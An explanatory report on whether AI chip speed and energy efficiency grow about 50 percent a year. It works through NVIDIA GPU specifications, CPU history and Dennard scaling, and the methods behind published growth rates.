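# Growth in AI chip speed and energy efficiency: is it 50 percent a year?

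## What the two growth rates measure

AI accelerators are chips built or adapted for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, but Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Forecasts of how much computing AI developers will have in five or ten years depend on how quickly these chips improve, and a common assumption is 50 percent a year.

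The claim is that a single chip's top arithmetic speed and its energy efficiency, measured as that speed per watt of power, each grow about 50 percent a year. Speed determines how many chips a developer must buy for a given computation, and efficiency determines how much computing a datacenter can do with the electricity it has.

Fifty percent is a round number near several published estimates, and it seems best not to treat it as any one researcher's finding. Published rates range from about 20 percent a year to over 60 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the lower rate for raw operations per second. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found the higher one for 16-bit arithmetic in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* Much of that spread depends on what each author counts as an operation and which chips the sample includes.

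### Operations, number formats and tensor cores

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the chip stores in a binary version of scientific notation. One GFLOPS is a billion of these per second, and one TFLOPS is a trillion. (The final S stands for "per second"; some authors write FLOP/s.)

A chip's speed depends heavily on its number format, or how many bits it uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and suits scientific simulation. AI developers can usually manage with fewer, so they use FP32, FP16 and, more recently, FP8 and FP4. One FP8 layout that NVIDIA (2022) described when it introduced its H100 chip uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, and the chip multiplies them faster. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues,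 though they note that NVIDIA's 2025 B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

A tensor core is a unit inside the chip that multiplies small matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, or two FLOPs. Each of the tensor cores that NVIDIA introduced in 2017 could multiply two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and add a third in one cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 FLOPs. Neural network computation is largely matrix multiplication, so tensor cores speed it up directly. For the H100, NVIDIA's preliminary FP16 figures were 120 TFLOPS on the ordinary cores and 1,000 on the tensor cores. AMD and Intel sell equivalents called Matrix Cores and Matrix Engines.

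Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have also been able to skip zeros. If at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, the chip leaves them out and finishes in up to half the time. NVIDIA's "sparse" speed figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, so it is twice the "dense" figure, which assumes no skipping. Only developers whose networks have zeros in this pattern benefit from the speedup.

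### Peak performance and utilisation

The speeds on a data sheet are peaks, which the maker calculates by multiplying the number of cores by the operations each performs per cycle and the cycles per second. The H100 SXM, the version for large servers, has 16,896 ordinary FP32 cores. At two operations per cycle, they reach the advertised 67 TFLOPS if the clock runs at about 1.98 billion cycles per second. No real program keeps every core busy on every cycle, because cores have to wait for data from memory and other chips. NVIDIA also bases the peak on the "boost" clock speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues point out a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before it gets too hot and slows down.

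Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives a range of 20 to 70 percent for training machine-learning models, compared with 5 to 20 percent for common supercomputing work. A chip with a peak of 990 TFLOPS might deliver about 200 to 690 TFLOPS in training.

Utilisation affects a growth rate only if it changes from one generation of chips to the next. If every generation reached 40 percent of its peak speed, delivered speed would grow exactly as fast as peak speed. If newer chips reach a smaller share than older ones did, peak figures overstate progress.

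### The H100 as a worked example

Energy efficiency is speed divided by power. Most authors use thermal design power (TDP) for power, which is the heat in watts that a chip's cooling system must be able to remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, so TDP can stand in for power consumption.

On its product page NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 TFLOPS for FP16 on tensor cores, with an asterisk, and at a TDP of up to 700 watts. The asterisk is easy to miss. In the data sheet NVIDIA explains it in a footnote: the figure assumes sparsity, and the dense speed is half as high. The dense calculation is then:

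989.5 TFLOPS ÷ 700 W = 1.41 TFLOPS per watt, or about 1,410 GFLOPS per watt

A watt is one joule per second, so the same number means 1,410 billion operations per joule, or roughly 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same value for the H100, up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt.

Other rows of the same data sheet give very different figures. The ordinary cores reach 67 TFLOPS in FP32, or 96 GFLOPS per watt. The tensor cores reach 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8 with sparsity, or about 5,650 GFLOPS per watt. The second figure is 59 times the first on the same chip, slightly more than the gain from ten years of growth at 50 percent a year. An analyst who compares an early chip's figure from one row with a later chip's figure from another can get almost any growth rate.

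"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is a different claim, of much faster growth than the two 50 percent rates. A 2024 version compares a 2016 chip's 19 TFLOPS in FP16 with a 2024 chip's 20,000 TFLOPS in FP4 with sparsity, a thousandfold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this to 138 percent a year and reject it as a measure of progress, partly because it relies on cutting the number of bits, which designers cannot keep doing.

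Efficiency also depends on how much power the maker lets the chip draw. NVIDIA sells a PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card that uses the same chip design with fewer active cores and a TDP of 300 to 350 watts. Its dense FP16 speed of about 757 TFLOPS gives 2,160 GFLOPS per watt at the upper power limit, 53 percent better than the SXM version. The advantage looks smaller in practice. NVIDIA reported in its H100 white paper that on ten applications the PCIe card delivered 65 percent of the SXM version's performance for 50 percent of the power, which makes it 30 percent more efficient.

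TDP is also an imprecise measure of power use. A chip's peak draw is often higher than its TDP and its average draw lower, and makers allow for different safety margins, so Epoch AI advises against using it for exact comparisons. Some of this error cancels out in a growth rate. If real consumption were always 80 percent of TDP, every efficiency figure would be off by the same factor, which would not change the growth rate.

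### From annual rates to doubling times

Authors state the same exponential trend in several ways. If g is the annual growth rate as a decimal (0.5 for 50 percent), then:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

growth over n years = (1 + g)ⁿ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 50 percent a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.405, or 1.7 years. A doubling time of T years converts to an annual growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1. The energy efficiency of machine-learning chips doubled every 3.0 years in Epoch AI's 2023 data, which converts to 26 percent a year. Epoch AI also expresses that trend as 0.10 "orders of magnitude" a year, meaning a tenfold gain in ten years.

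| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.0 years | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 34% | 2.4 years | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 5.4 times | 29 times |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 7.6 times | 58 times |
| 62% | 1.4 years | 11.2 times | 124 times |

Modest disagreements about annual growth become large through compounding. After five years, a forecast based on 50 percent growth is 1.8 times as high as one based on 34 percent, and after ten years it is 3 times as high.

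### How speed, efficiency and power fit together

Because efficiency is speed divided by power, speed is efficiency multiplied by power. The same holds for growth from one year to the next:

growth factor in speed = growth factor in efficiency × growth factor in power per chip

A growth factor is 1 plus the growth rate, so 50 percent growth is a factor of 1.5. Speed and efficiency can both grow by that factor only if power per chip stays constant, which is a growth factor of 1.

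Power per chip has risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the TDP of each year's top-performing NVIDIA datacenter GPU grew 8.6 percent a year. If that continues, 50 percent growth in speed implies only 38 percent growth in efficiency (1.5 / 1.086 = 1.38), and 50 percent growth in efficiency implies 63 percent growth in speed. A forecaster could ignore the difference over a single year, but over ten years power per chip would rise by a factor of 2.3, and forecasts based on the two claims would differ by the same factor.

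A chip maker can raise speed without raising efficiency. If it joins two identical pieces of silicon in one package and sells the result as one chip, speed and power both double, and operations per watt stay the same. NVIDIA has put more than one piece of silicon in a package since its Blackwell generation of 2024, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count each such package as a single GPU. This is reasonable because buyers purchase and program the package as one device, but it means that some of the growth in speed per chip comes from more silicon per chip.

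When electricity is the limit, only the growth rate of efficiency matters. A datacenter with 100 megawatts for H100s, not counting cooling and other equipment, could run about 143,000 of them, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10²⁰ dense FP16 operations per second. Chips with 50 percent better efficiency would raise that peak by half, whether each chip was faster at the same power or equally fast at lower power.

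Neither claim is about cost, though forecasters often quote performance per dollar alongside them. Performance per dollar can grow much more slowly than speed. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective.

### How researchers fit a growth rate

A crude way to find a growth rate is to compare only the first and last chips. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the power of the top GPUs rose from 170.9 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 10.9 percent a year. Their figure of 8.6 percent is lower because it uses all the chips in the series, so an unusual chip at either end affects it less.

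That figure comes from a log-linear fit. The researcher plots each chip's release date on the horizontal axis and the natural logarithm of its speed (or power, or efficiency) on the vertical axis. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on such a plot. Software then finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. If the slope of the line is β, the annual growth rate is e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. Growth of 50 percent a year therefore corresponds to a slope of 0.405, not 0.5.

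Speed equals efficiency times power, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the fitted growth factors also multiply if all three come from the same chips. For the top GPUs of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 efficiency grew 55.4 percent a year and power grew 8.6 percent. Multiplying 1.554 by 1.086 gives 1.688, or 68.8 percent growth in speed, close to their fitted 68.7 percent. This match confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence for either rate. The relationship need not hold between a speed figure from one study and an efficiency figure from another.

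A straight line also hides sudden jumps. Suppose chips did not improve for nine years, suddenly became ten times faster, and then did not improve for another nine. With evenly spaced releases, a log-linear fit would show growth of about 21 percent a year. This matters because Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly a factor of ten in FP16 speed to the arrival of FP16 hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, close to the middle of their record.

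Published rates usually come with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how widely the points scatter around the trend line. To compute its intervals, Epoch AI drew 1,000 random samples from its list of chips, with repeats allowed, fitted a trend to each, and kept the middle 90 percent of the results. For energy efficiency in FP32, this gave a doubling time of 2.7 to 3.3 years, or growth of 23 to 29 percent a year. Over a decade, even that fairly narrow range means efficiency could grow anywhere from 8 to 13 times.

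Such an interval covers scatter among the chips in the sample, but not the choice of sample, the number format, or the chance that the trend will change. Growth of 50 percent a year lies far outside Epoch AI's range, which is good evidence against that rate for the FP32 efficiency of those chips. It is much weaker evidence about FP16 arithmetic on tensor cores, which the FP32 figures leave out and which AI developers now use far more than FP32.

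## The historical record of earlier processors

The speed of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software on PCs and servers, grew about 50 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. The energy efficiency of computers grew at a similar rate for about half a century. Growth in both slowed sharply in the early 2000s.

### Speed

The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson have charted CPU speed in successive editions of their textbook, *Computer Architecture*. In the latest edition, the seventh (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), the chart is in the opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026). The chart starts in 1978 with the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer, and compares later machines with it on the integer benchmarks of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). These benchmarks are real programs, such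 as a compiler and a file compressor, that work mostly with whole numbers. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates.

| Period | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time | Main reasons Hennessy and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Better manufacturing technology |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | New processor designs and the switch to microprocessors |
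| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Power limits, and few instructions left to overlap |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Partly the limits of dividing work among cores |
| since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | Slower growth in transistor counts |

Growth of 52 percent a year for seventeen years multiplies speed by about 1,200. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that better manufacturing alone would have increased speed by about 35 percent a year. The rest came from design changes. Engineers simplified the processor's instructions, overlapped their execution, and added caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. By 2003 these changes had made the best microprocessors 7.5 times as fast as better manufacturing alone would have.

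Two of these sources of growth began to run out at about the same time. Faster clocks began to require too much power, and designers had already overlapped most of the instructions that could safely run together. In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single processors and, like its competitors, turned to chips with several processor cores. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Under Amdahl's law, a program that must do 10 percent of its work in sequence can run at most 10 times as fast as it would on one core, however many cores the chip has.

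Someone who assumed in 2003 that CPUs would keep gaining 52 percent a year would have expected them to be 66 times as fast by 2013. Because growth slowed, they became at most 6.6 times as fast, going by the rates in the table.

SPEC measures how fast a chip runs whole programs, while TFLOPS measures its theoretical peak, so the series is not a direct precedent for growth in TFLOPS. An eight-core CPU has eight times the peak speed of one of its cores, even if a given program can use only one. Peak CPU speed probably grew faster after 2003 than the table shows. Hennessy and colleagues also warn that the fastest results since 2007 come from software that automatically spreads a program over several cores, which makes the speed of a single core harder to judge. The choice of integer programs matters less, because they report that floating-point performance followed the same pattern, with annual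 growth typically one or two percentage points higher.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) compiled a similar record for energy efficiency. For each computer, it divided the number of computations the machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The record runs from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer announced in 1946, to models from 2009. Over the whole period, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, which is growth of about 55 percent a year. This trend is now known as Koomey's law.

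The PCs in the sample are the closest precedent for the two claims about accelerators. From 1975 to 2009, their efficiency doubled every 1.52 years and their speed every 1.50 years, or by 58 and 59 percent a year. Because these rates were so similar, a PC's power at full load barely changed on average over those 34 years, which is the condition for both claims to hold at once.

The improvement in efficiency had already slowed when Koomey and colleagues predicted that it would continue. They cited the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that efficiency could in theory rise by a factor of 10¹¹, and noted that computers had since gained only about 4 × 10⁴. But the distance to Feynman's limit was a poor guide to how fast engineers would approach it. In *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*, Koomey (2015) and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD put the doubling time after 2000 at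 2.7 years. A year later, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey gave 2.6 years, or 31 percent a year, after re-examining the 2011 data. The single trend line through 63 years had obscured slower growth in the last nine.

AMD's own figures for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower line. This is fairly good confirmation of that rate, since AMD had no obvious reason to understate its progress. DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, a repost of a 2016 article by Koomey and Naffziger, puts the gain over ten years at 100-fold if efficiency doubles every year and a half and 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years.

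Koomey and Naffziger also reported a faster rate of improvement for "typical-use" efficiency, which accounts for the power a computer draws while idle or on standby. According to AMD's data, it was on course to double about every 1.5 years between 2008 and 2020. This measure is useful for laptops, which are idle most of the day, but has little relevance to accelerators, which developers buy to keep busy.

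Newer studies of supercomputers also find slower growth than Koomey's law. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that between 2008 and 2023 maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years (35 percent a year) and performance every 1.85 years (45 percent). Their data covered 9,682 entries from thirty editions of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers (University of Granada, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*, 2024). *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) shows the best efficiency on record rising from 4.5 GFLOPS per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, which is roughly 31 percent a year. Many of the most efficient machines use GPUs, so the record no longer covers CPUs alone.

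In *16 Years of SPEC Power*, Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues (2024) analysed 676 benchmark results for servers with Intel and AMD processors. Efficiency kept rising, but mean power at full load also rose, from 119 watts per processor socket in results up to 2010 to 303 watts in results since 2022. Part of the extra speed therefore came from using more power. The benchmark consists mainly of integer work in Java, and Tröpgen and colleagues caution against applying its efficiency trend to floating-point work or accelerators.

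### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not speed or power, though people often credit it for the growth of this period. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never made the popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months, though it happens to fit the PC data well.

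More transistors do not by themselves make a chip efficient. If each one used as much power as before, a chip with twice as many would need twice the power and produce twice the heat. Dennard scaling explains why this did not happen for three decades. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, behaves as engineers shrink it. Suppose they divide its length, its width, the thickness of its insulating layer and its operating voltage all by 1.41, the square root of two:

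1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it must store per volt in order to switch, falls by a factor of 1.41.
3. It switches 1.41 times as fast, so the chip's clock can run 1.41 times as fast.
4. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by 1.41 × 1.41², or 2.8.
5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. Each transistor uses 2.8 times less energy per switch but switches 1.41 times as often, so its power halves.
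6. Twice as many transistors at half the power each leave the power per square millimetre unchanged.

The new chip can perform 2.8 times as many switching operations per second as the old one for the same power. If a new generation arrives every two years, speed and efficiency both grow 68 percent a year. Real computers gained somewhat less because designers could not turn every extra transistor into useful work.

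Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, engineers who kept adding transistors would eventually have built a chip that melted. This seems right for the decades before 2004 but too strong afterwards. Hennessy and colleagues date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, and Koomey dates it to around 2000, yet transistor counts kept growing at close to Moore's rate for years. Designers kept chips from overheating by holding clock speeds down and leaving parts of the chip idle.

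Moore's law has since slowed too. Hennessy and colleagues start from the newest Intel microprocessor in their 2010 edition, which had 1.17 billion transistors, and project 106 billion for 2022. Apple's M2 of that year had 20 billion, about a fifth as many. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the M2 is a laptop chip and larger chips of the time had more transistors.

### Why voltages stopped falling

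Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage with every generation, and leakage made that impossible. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a certain threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower operating voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold as well. But a small current leaks through the transistor even when the gate voltage is below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 thousandths of a volt increases the leakage about tenfold.

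That sensitivity depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor, so shrinking does not help. Early chips ran at several volts and leaked so little that engineers could ignore the leakage. By about 2004, high-performance chips ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage accounted for a significant part of their power use. Cutting the voltage further would have saved switching energy but wasted more through leakage. The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that electrons could pass straight through it, which caused a second kind of leakage.

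It follows from the six steps that if engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of 1.41 but keep the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.41 instead of 2.8. At the faster clock speed, each transistor uses as much power as before, so the power per square millimetre doubles. Clock speeds stalled as a result, and *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) names power as the principal reason. The efficiency gain per generation drops from 2.8 to 1.41, or from 68 to 19 percent a year. Koomey's 31 percent after 2000 lies between these idealised rates, so better designs and small voltage cuts presumably made up some of the loss.

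### How far the comparison with accelerators holds

Accelerators use the same kind of transistor as CPUs and lost Dennard scaling at the same time, which weakens the simplest version of the analogy. Del Sozzo and colleagues' record of NVIDIA chips begins in 2007, a few years after Dennard scaling ended by either date. The fast growth they measured happened without Dennard scaling, so losing it cannot be what ends that growth.

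Accelerators kept improving because most of their work can be done in parallel. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices produces a million results, none of which depends on any other. The sequential share of the work, which limits CPUs under Amdahl's law, is very small. Designers can therefore use extra transistors for more arithmetic units and expect programs to use them, as long as memory can supply the data. Specialisation also saves energy. A CPU uses much of its power to fetch and schedule instructions, while a single instruction to a tensor core starts many multiplications. Hennessy and colleagues regard specialisation as the only path left to large improvements in speed, energy and cost.

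Both sources of growth are limited. A chipmaker can introduce tensor cores only once, and after that it has to enlarge or refine them. More arithmetic units need more silicon and, unless each operation uses less energy, more power. Accelerator growth could therefore slow for reasons specific to accelerators, and we can't predict when from the history of CPUs.

The history gives a sense of how much warning a forecaster might get. Engineers anticipated leakage. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* notes that Dennard's 1974 paper already mentions it as a limit on scaling. A 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote gave guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and expected leakage to remain fairly manageable until then, which was close to when it actually became a serious problem. It was much less certain whether anyone would find a way around the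 problem, and nobody found one that restored the old rate of improvement in single-processor speed.

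## Specifications of Nvidia datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues published the estimates closest to both claims. Across 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025, they found that peak speed grew 62.3 percent a year in FP16 and 51.4 percent in FP32, while power per chip grew 4.6 percent. Efficiency therefore grew about 55 percent a year in FP16 and 45 percent in FP32. The FP16 speed of each year's fastest GPU grew 68.7 percent a year, a little more slowly than the speed of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s.

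A large part of that growth came from NVIDIA's move in 2016 and 2017 from ordinary 32-bit units to 16-bit tensor cores for AI arithmetic. Excluding that jump, the fastest chips gained roughly 40 percent a year in speed and a little under 30 percent in efficiency.

### Data and method

Del Sozzo and his co-authors at MIT FutureTech, a research group, set out to cover every GPU that NVIDIA has released for datacenters, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out gaming and workstation cards because differences between consumer products would have added noise. They also left out "superchips", which combine a GPU with a CPU. NVIDIA has over 90 percent of the datacenter GPU market, so the sample represents the hardware that most AI developers use, though it has no Google TPUs.

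Del Sozzo and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2026, and its abstract gives doubling times of 1.44 years for FP16 and 1.69 years for FP32. Their revision has one more chip in the sample and slightly different rates, with FP16 and FP32 changing by half a percentage point or less.

The technical details come from NVIDIA's white papers and data sheets, with gaps filled from two online databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz. NVIDIA has published less about its newest chips than it used to, so some values for the B100, B200 and B300 had to be inferred from the specifications of HGX, NVIDIA's platform that links several GPUs. This is a small weakness, but it affects chips at the end of the trend line, which influence its slope more than chips in the middle.

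Speed in the study is peak speed, and power is TDP. Where a chip has tensor cores for a given format, the authors use the tensor-core speed and ignore the ordinary cores, since the two speeds cannot be added together. They chose peak speeds over benchmarks because benchmark results do not exist for all the GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They left out FP8 and FP4 on the grounds that speed in those formats is usually a fixed multiple of FP16 tensor-core speed.

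To track the top of the range, they also picked the best chips of each year, 18 in all. A chip qualified if it had a known launch price and the highest average of its FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks. FP16 speeds are much higher than FP64 speeds on recent chips, so the average depends mostly on FP16.

### Growth in speed

The table gives annual growth rates for both samples. Entries marked "about" come from multiplying or dividing the study's other rates. The FP64 rates per watt are calculated from the gaps and doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues report.

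| Quantity | All 102 chips | Best chips of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | about 58% |
| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 cores | 40.1% | 41.2% |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 cores | 20.1% | – |
| TDP | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| FP16 speed per watt | about 55% | 55.4% |
| FP32 speed per watt | about 45% | about 45% |
| FP64 speed per watt, many FP64 cores | 32–34% | lower than for all chips |
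| FP64 speed per watt, few FP64 cores | 14% | – |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |

The top chip's FP16 speed rose from 0.35 TFLOPS in 2007 to 2,250 TFLOPS in 2025, a factor of about 6,500. All speeds in the table are dense. If a developer can use sparsity, the annual growth rates for all chips rise by about ten percentage points, to 73 percent for FP16 and 61 percent for FP32. Sparsity doubles a chip's speed, but NVIDIA introduced it only in 2020, so it raises only the later speeds and makes the trend steeper.

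FP64 has two rows because NVIDIA gives some chips far more FP64 cores than others. A GPU's cores are grouped into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The chip in the A100 has 32 FP64 cores in each block, while the one in the A40, a card from the same generation that also handles graphics, has two. Del Sozzo and colleagues set the cutoff at eight per block. FP64 speed peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, as NVIDIA has used the chip space for formats that AI developers use more. The B300 has so few FP64 cores that it is left out of the best-of-year FP64 series. Including it would lower the estimated growth rate below 41.2 percent.

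The paper measures how closely the chips follow these lines with R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of speed that the trend line accounts for. Across all chips, R² is 0.91 for FP16 and 0.88 for FP32. For the best-of-year chips, it is 0.98 and 0.96. The paper also gives 90 percent confidence intervals, using standard errors that allow for uneven scatter. A simpler textbook formula, which assumes even scatter and needs only R² and the number of chips, gives rough ranges of 58 to 66 percent for FP16 speed and 48 to 55 percent for FP32 speed. By this rough estimate, 50 percent a year fits the FP32 record but is too low for FP16.

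Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 102 chips as independent evidence when many are versions of the same product. For example, the list includes six variants of the K40 and sixteen models from the Ampere generation of 2020.

### Growth in power and efficiency

For the best-of-year chips, the rates for speed and power imply the 55 percent growth in efficiency already given (1.687 / 1.086 = 1.55). Across all chips, the same division gives almost the same result:

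1.623 / 1.046 = 1.55, or 55 percent a year

Del Sozzo and colleagues likewise found no difference in FP16 efficiency between the two samples. The top chips gained speed faster than the full range only because their power also rose faster. A forecaster who uses the best-of-year speed rate of 68.7 percent should therefore also assume that power per chip grows 8.6 percent a year, or doubles every 8.4 years.

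For FP32, efficiency grew about 45 percent a year in both samples. The rough formula gives 52 to 59 percent for FP16 efficiency across all chips and 42 to 48 percent for FP32. A claim of 50 percent growth in efficiency falls between these two ranges.

The 4.6 percent rate for power is a poor guide to the chips in large AI datacenters. R² for TDP across all chips is 0.16, so release date is a weak predictor of a chip's power draw. This is because a standard PCIe card can draw about 300 watts before it needs special cabling and power supplies, and in the first version of the data, 60 of the 101 chips had a TDP between 200 and 300 watts. The best-of-year chips, which include the large server modules, follow their trend much better, with an R² of 0.73.

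Nvidia's latest top-of-the-range GPU is less energy-efficient in FP16 than its predecessor. The B200 of 2024 reaches 2,250 dense FP16 TFLOPS at 1,000 watts, or 2.25 TFLOPS per watt. The B300 has the same FP16 peak at 1,100 watts, or 2.05 TFLOPS per watt. The B300's gain in speed is in FP4, which the study leaves out. One generation is too little to establish a slowdown, but buyers who still work in 16 bits got no improvement in 2025.

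### Boost clocks and TDP

Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that peak speed at the boost clock and TDP do not reflect a chip's speed and power draw in real use, and they plan further work with real benchmarks. They estimate that TDP is about two-thirds of a chip's maximum power draw, so a B300 might briefly draw around 1,650 watts.

A constant error of this kind cancels out of a growth rate, and even one that changes over time has little effect. If the top chip of 2007 could sustain 95 percent of its boost clock and the top chip of 2025 only 80 percent, the growth in FP16 speed would fall only from 68.7 to about 67 percent a year, because the change is spread over 18 years. A similar drift in the ratio between TDP and real consumption would have about as little effect on the growth in efficiency. Boost clocks and TDP are therefore unlikely to explain why the study's rates are so high.

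### Memory bandwidth and price

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its main memory, grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed. It rose 22.6 percent a year across all chips and 29.6 percent for the best-of-year chips. Even that growth relied on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which NVIDIA began to use in 2016. Manufacturers stack HBM in layers and place it beside the processor. The fastest of the first chips with HBM read 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the best chip of the previous generation.

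The C870 could perform 4.5 operations in the time it needed to read one byte from memory. The best recent chips can perform close to 300 in FP16. A program has to reuse each number many times to keep such a chip busy. Multiplying large matrices allows this, but many other steps in a neural network do not. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore warn of a "memory wall", a point at which faster arithmetic stops helping because data arrives too slowly. Using fewer bits per number eases the problem because each byte then holds more numbers, but some accuracy is lost.

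Launch prices, not adjusted for inflation, rose 14.8 percent a year across all chips and 22.7 percent a year for the best-of-year chips. FP16 speed per dollar therefore grew 41 percent a year across all chips, more slowly than speed per watt. The price data is the weakest in the study because it covers only 68 of the 102 chips, NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own.

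### Choices that raise the rates

Three choices in the method raise the growth rates. All three are stated openly and there are reasons for each, but a forecaster needs to know how much they add.

Before 2016, NVIDIA's chips had no hardware for FP16. Software could emulate 16-bit arithmetic on the FP32 units, but it ran no faster, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 speed as the FP16 speed of those chips. This fairly reflects what a buyer could get at the time, but it means that the FP16 series switches from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halfway through, so a one-time cut in precision counts as growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like the mixing of formats they criticise in Huang's law. They reply that the old chips did run 16-bit work at that speed, and that they do not assume the number of bits can keep falling.

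If halving the number of bits doubled the speed in 2016, it added about ten percentage points to the best-of-year growth rate, which would otherwise be about 59 percent. Tensor cores added more. Together the two changes raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold, and the trend is a single straight line fitted to the whole record, including that jump.

In the first section's example, a tenfold jump halfway through an 18-year record produced a fitted trend of 21 percent a year, which is a slope of about 0.192. A comparison of the first and last chips would count the same jump as only ln 10 / 18, or 0.128 a year. We can take 0.192 off the slopes for the best-of-year chips, on the assumption that the jump cost no extra power:

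- speed: ln 1.687 − 0.192 = 0.331, or 39 percent a year
- efficiency: ln 1.554 − 0.192 = 0.249, or 28 percent a year

This correction is rough, and it would understate growth in a world without tensor cores, because NVIDIA would have used the silicon for something else and perhaps gained speed that way. It is more useful for predicting future growth, since chips can switch from 32-bit ordinary cores to 16-bit tensor cores only once.

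FP16 efficiency rose about a thousandfold from the C870 to the B300, or 47 percent a year, but the fitted rate is 55.4 percent. Part of the gap comes from the B300's high power. The fit also gives extra weight to the jump, which would widen the gap further.

The FP32 figures depend on what counts as a 32-bit operation. In 2020 NVIDIA added a format called TF32 to its tensor cores. TF32 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 but is only as precise as FP16. Programs can feed FP32 numbers to the tensor cores, which round them to TF32 before multiplying them. The FP32 series does not separate the two formats, so from 2020 it records TF32 speed.

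The highest FP32 figure in the study is 1,125 TFLOPS, which is the B200's speed in TF32. HMC Tech's *All NVIDIA Server GPUs*, an unofficial database, lists the same chip at 75.8 TFLOPS in true FP32 on its ordinary cores, about a fifteenth as much. The database seems reliable on this point, because its figure for the H200, 66.9 TFLOPS, agrees with NVIDIA's figure of 67 for the H100, which has the same number of cores.

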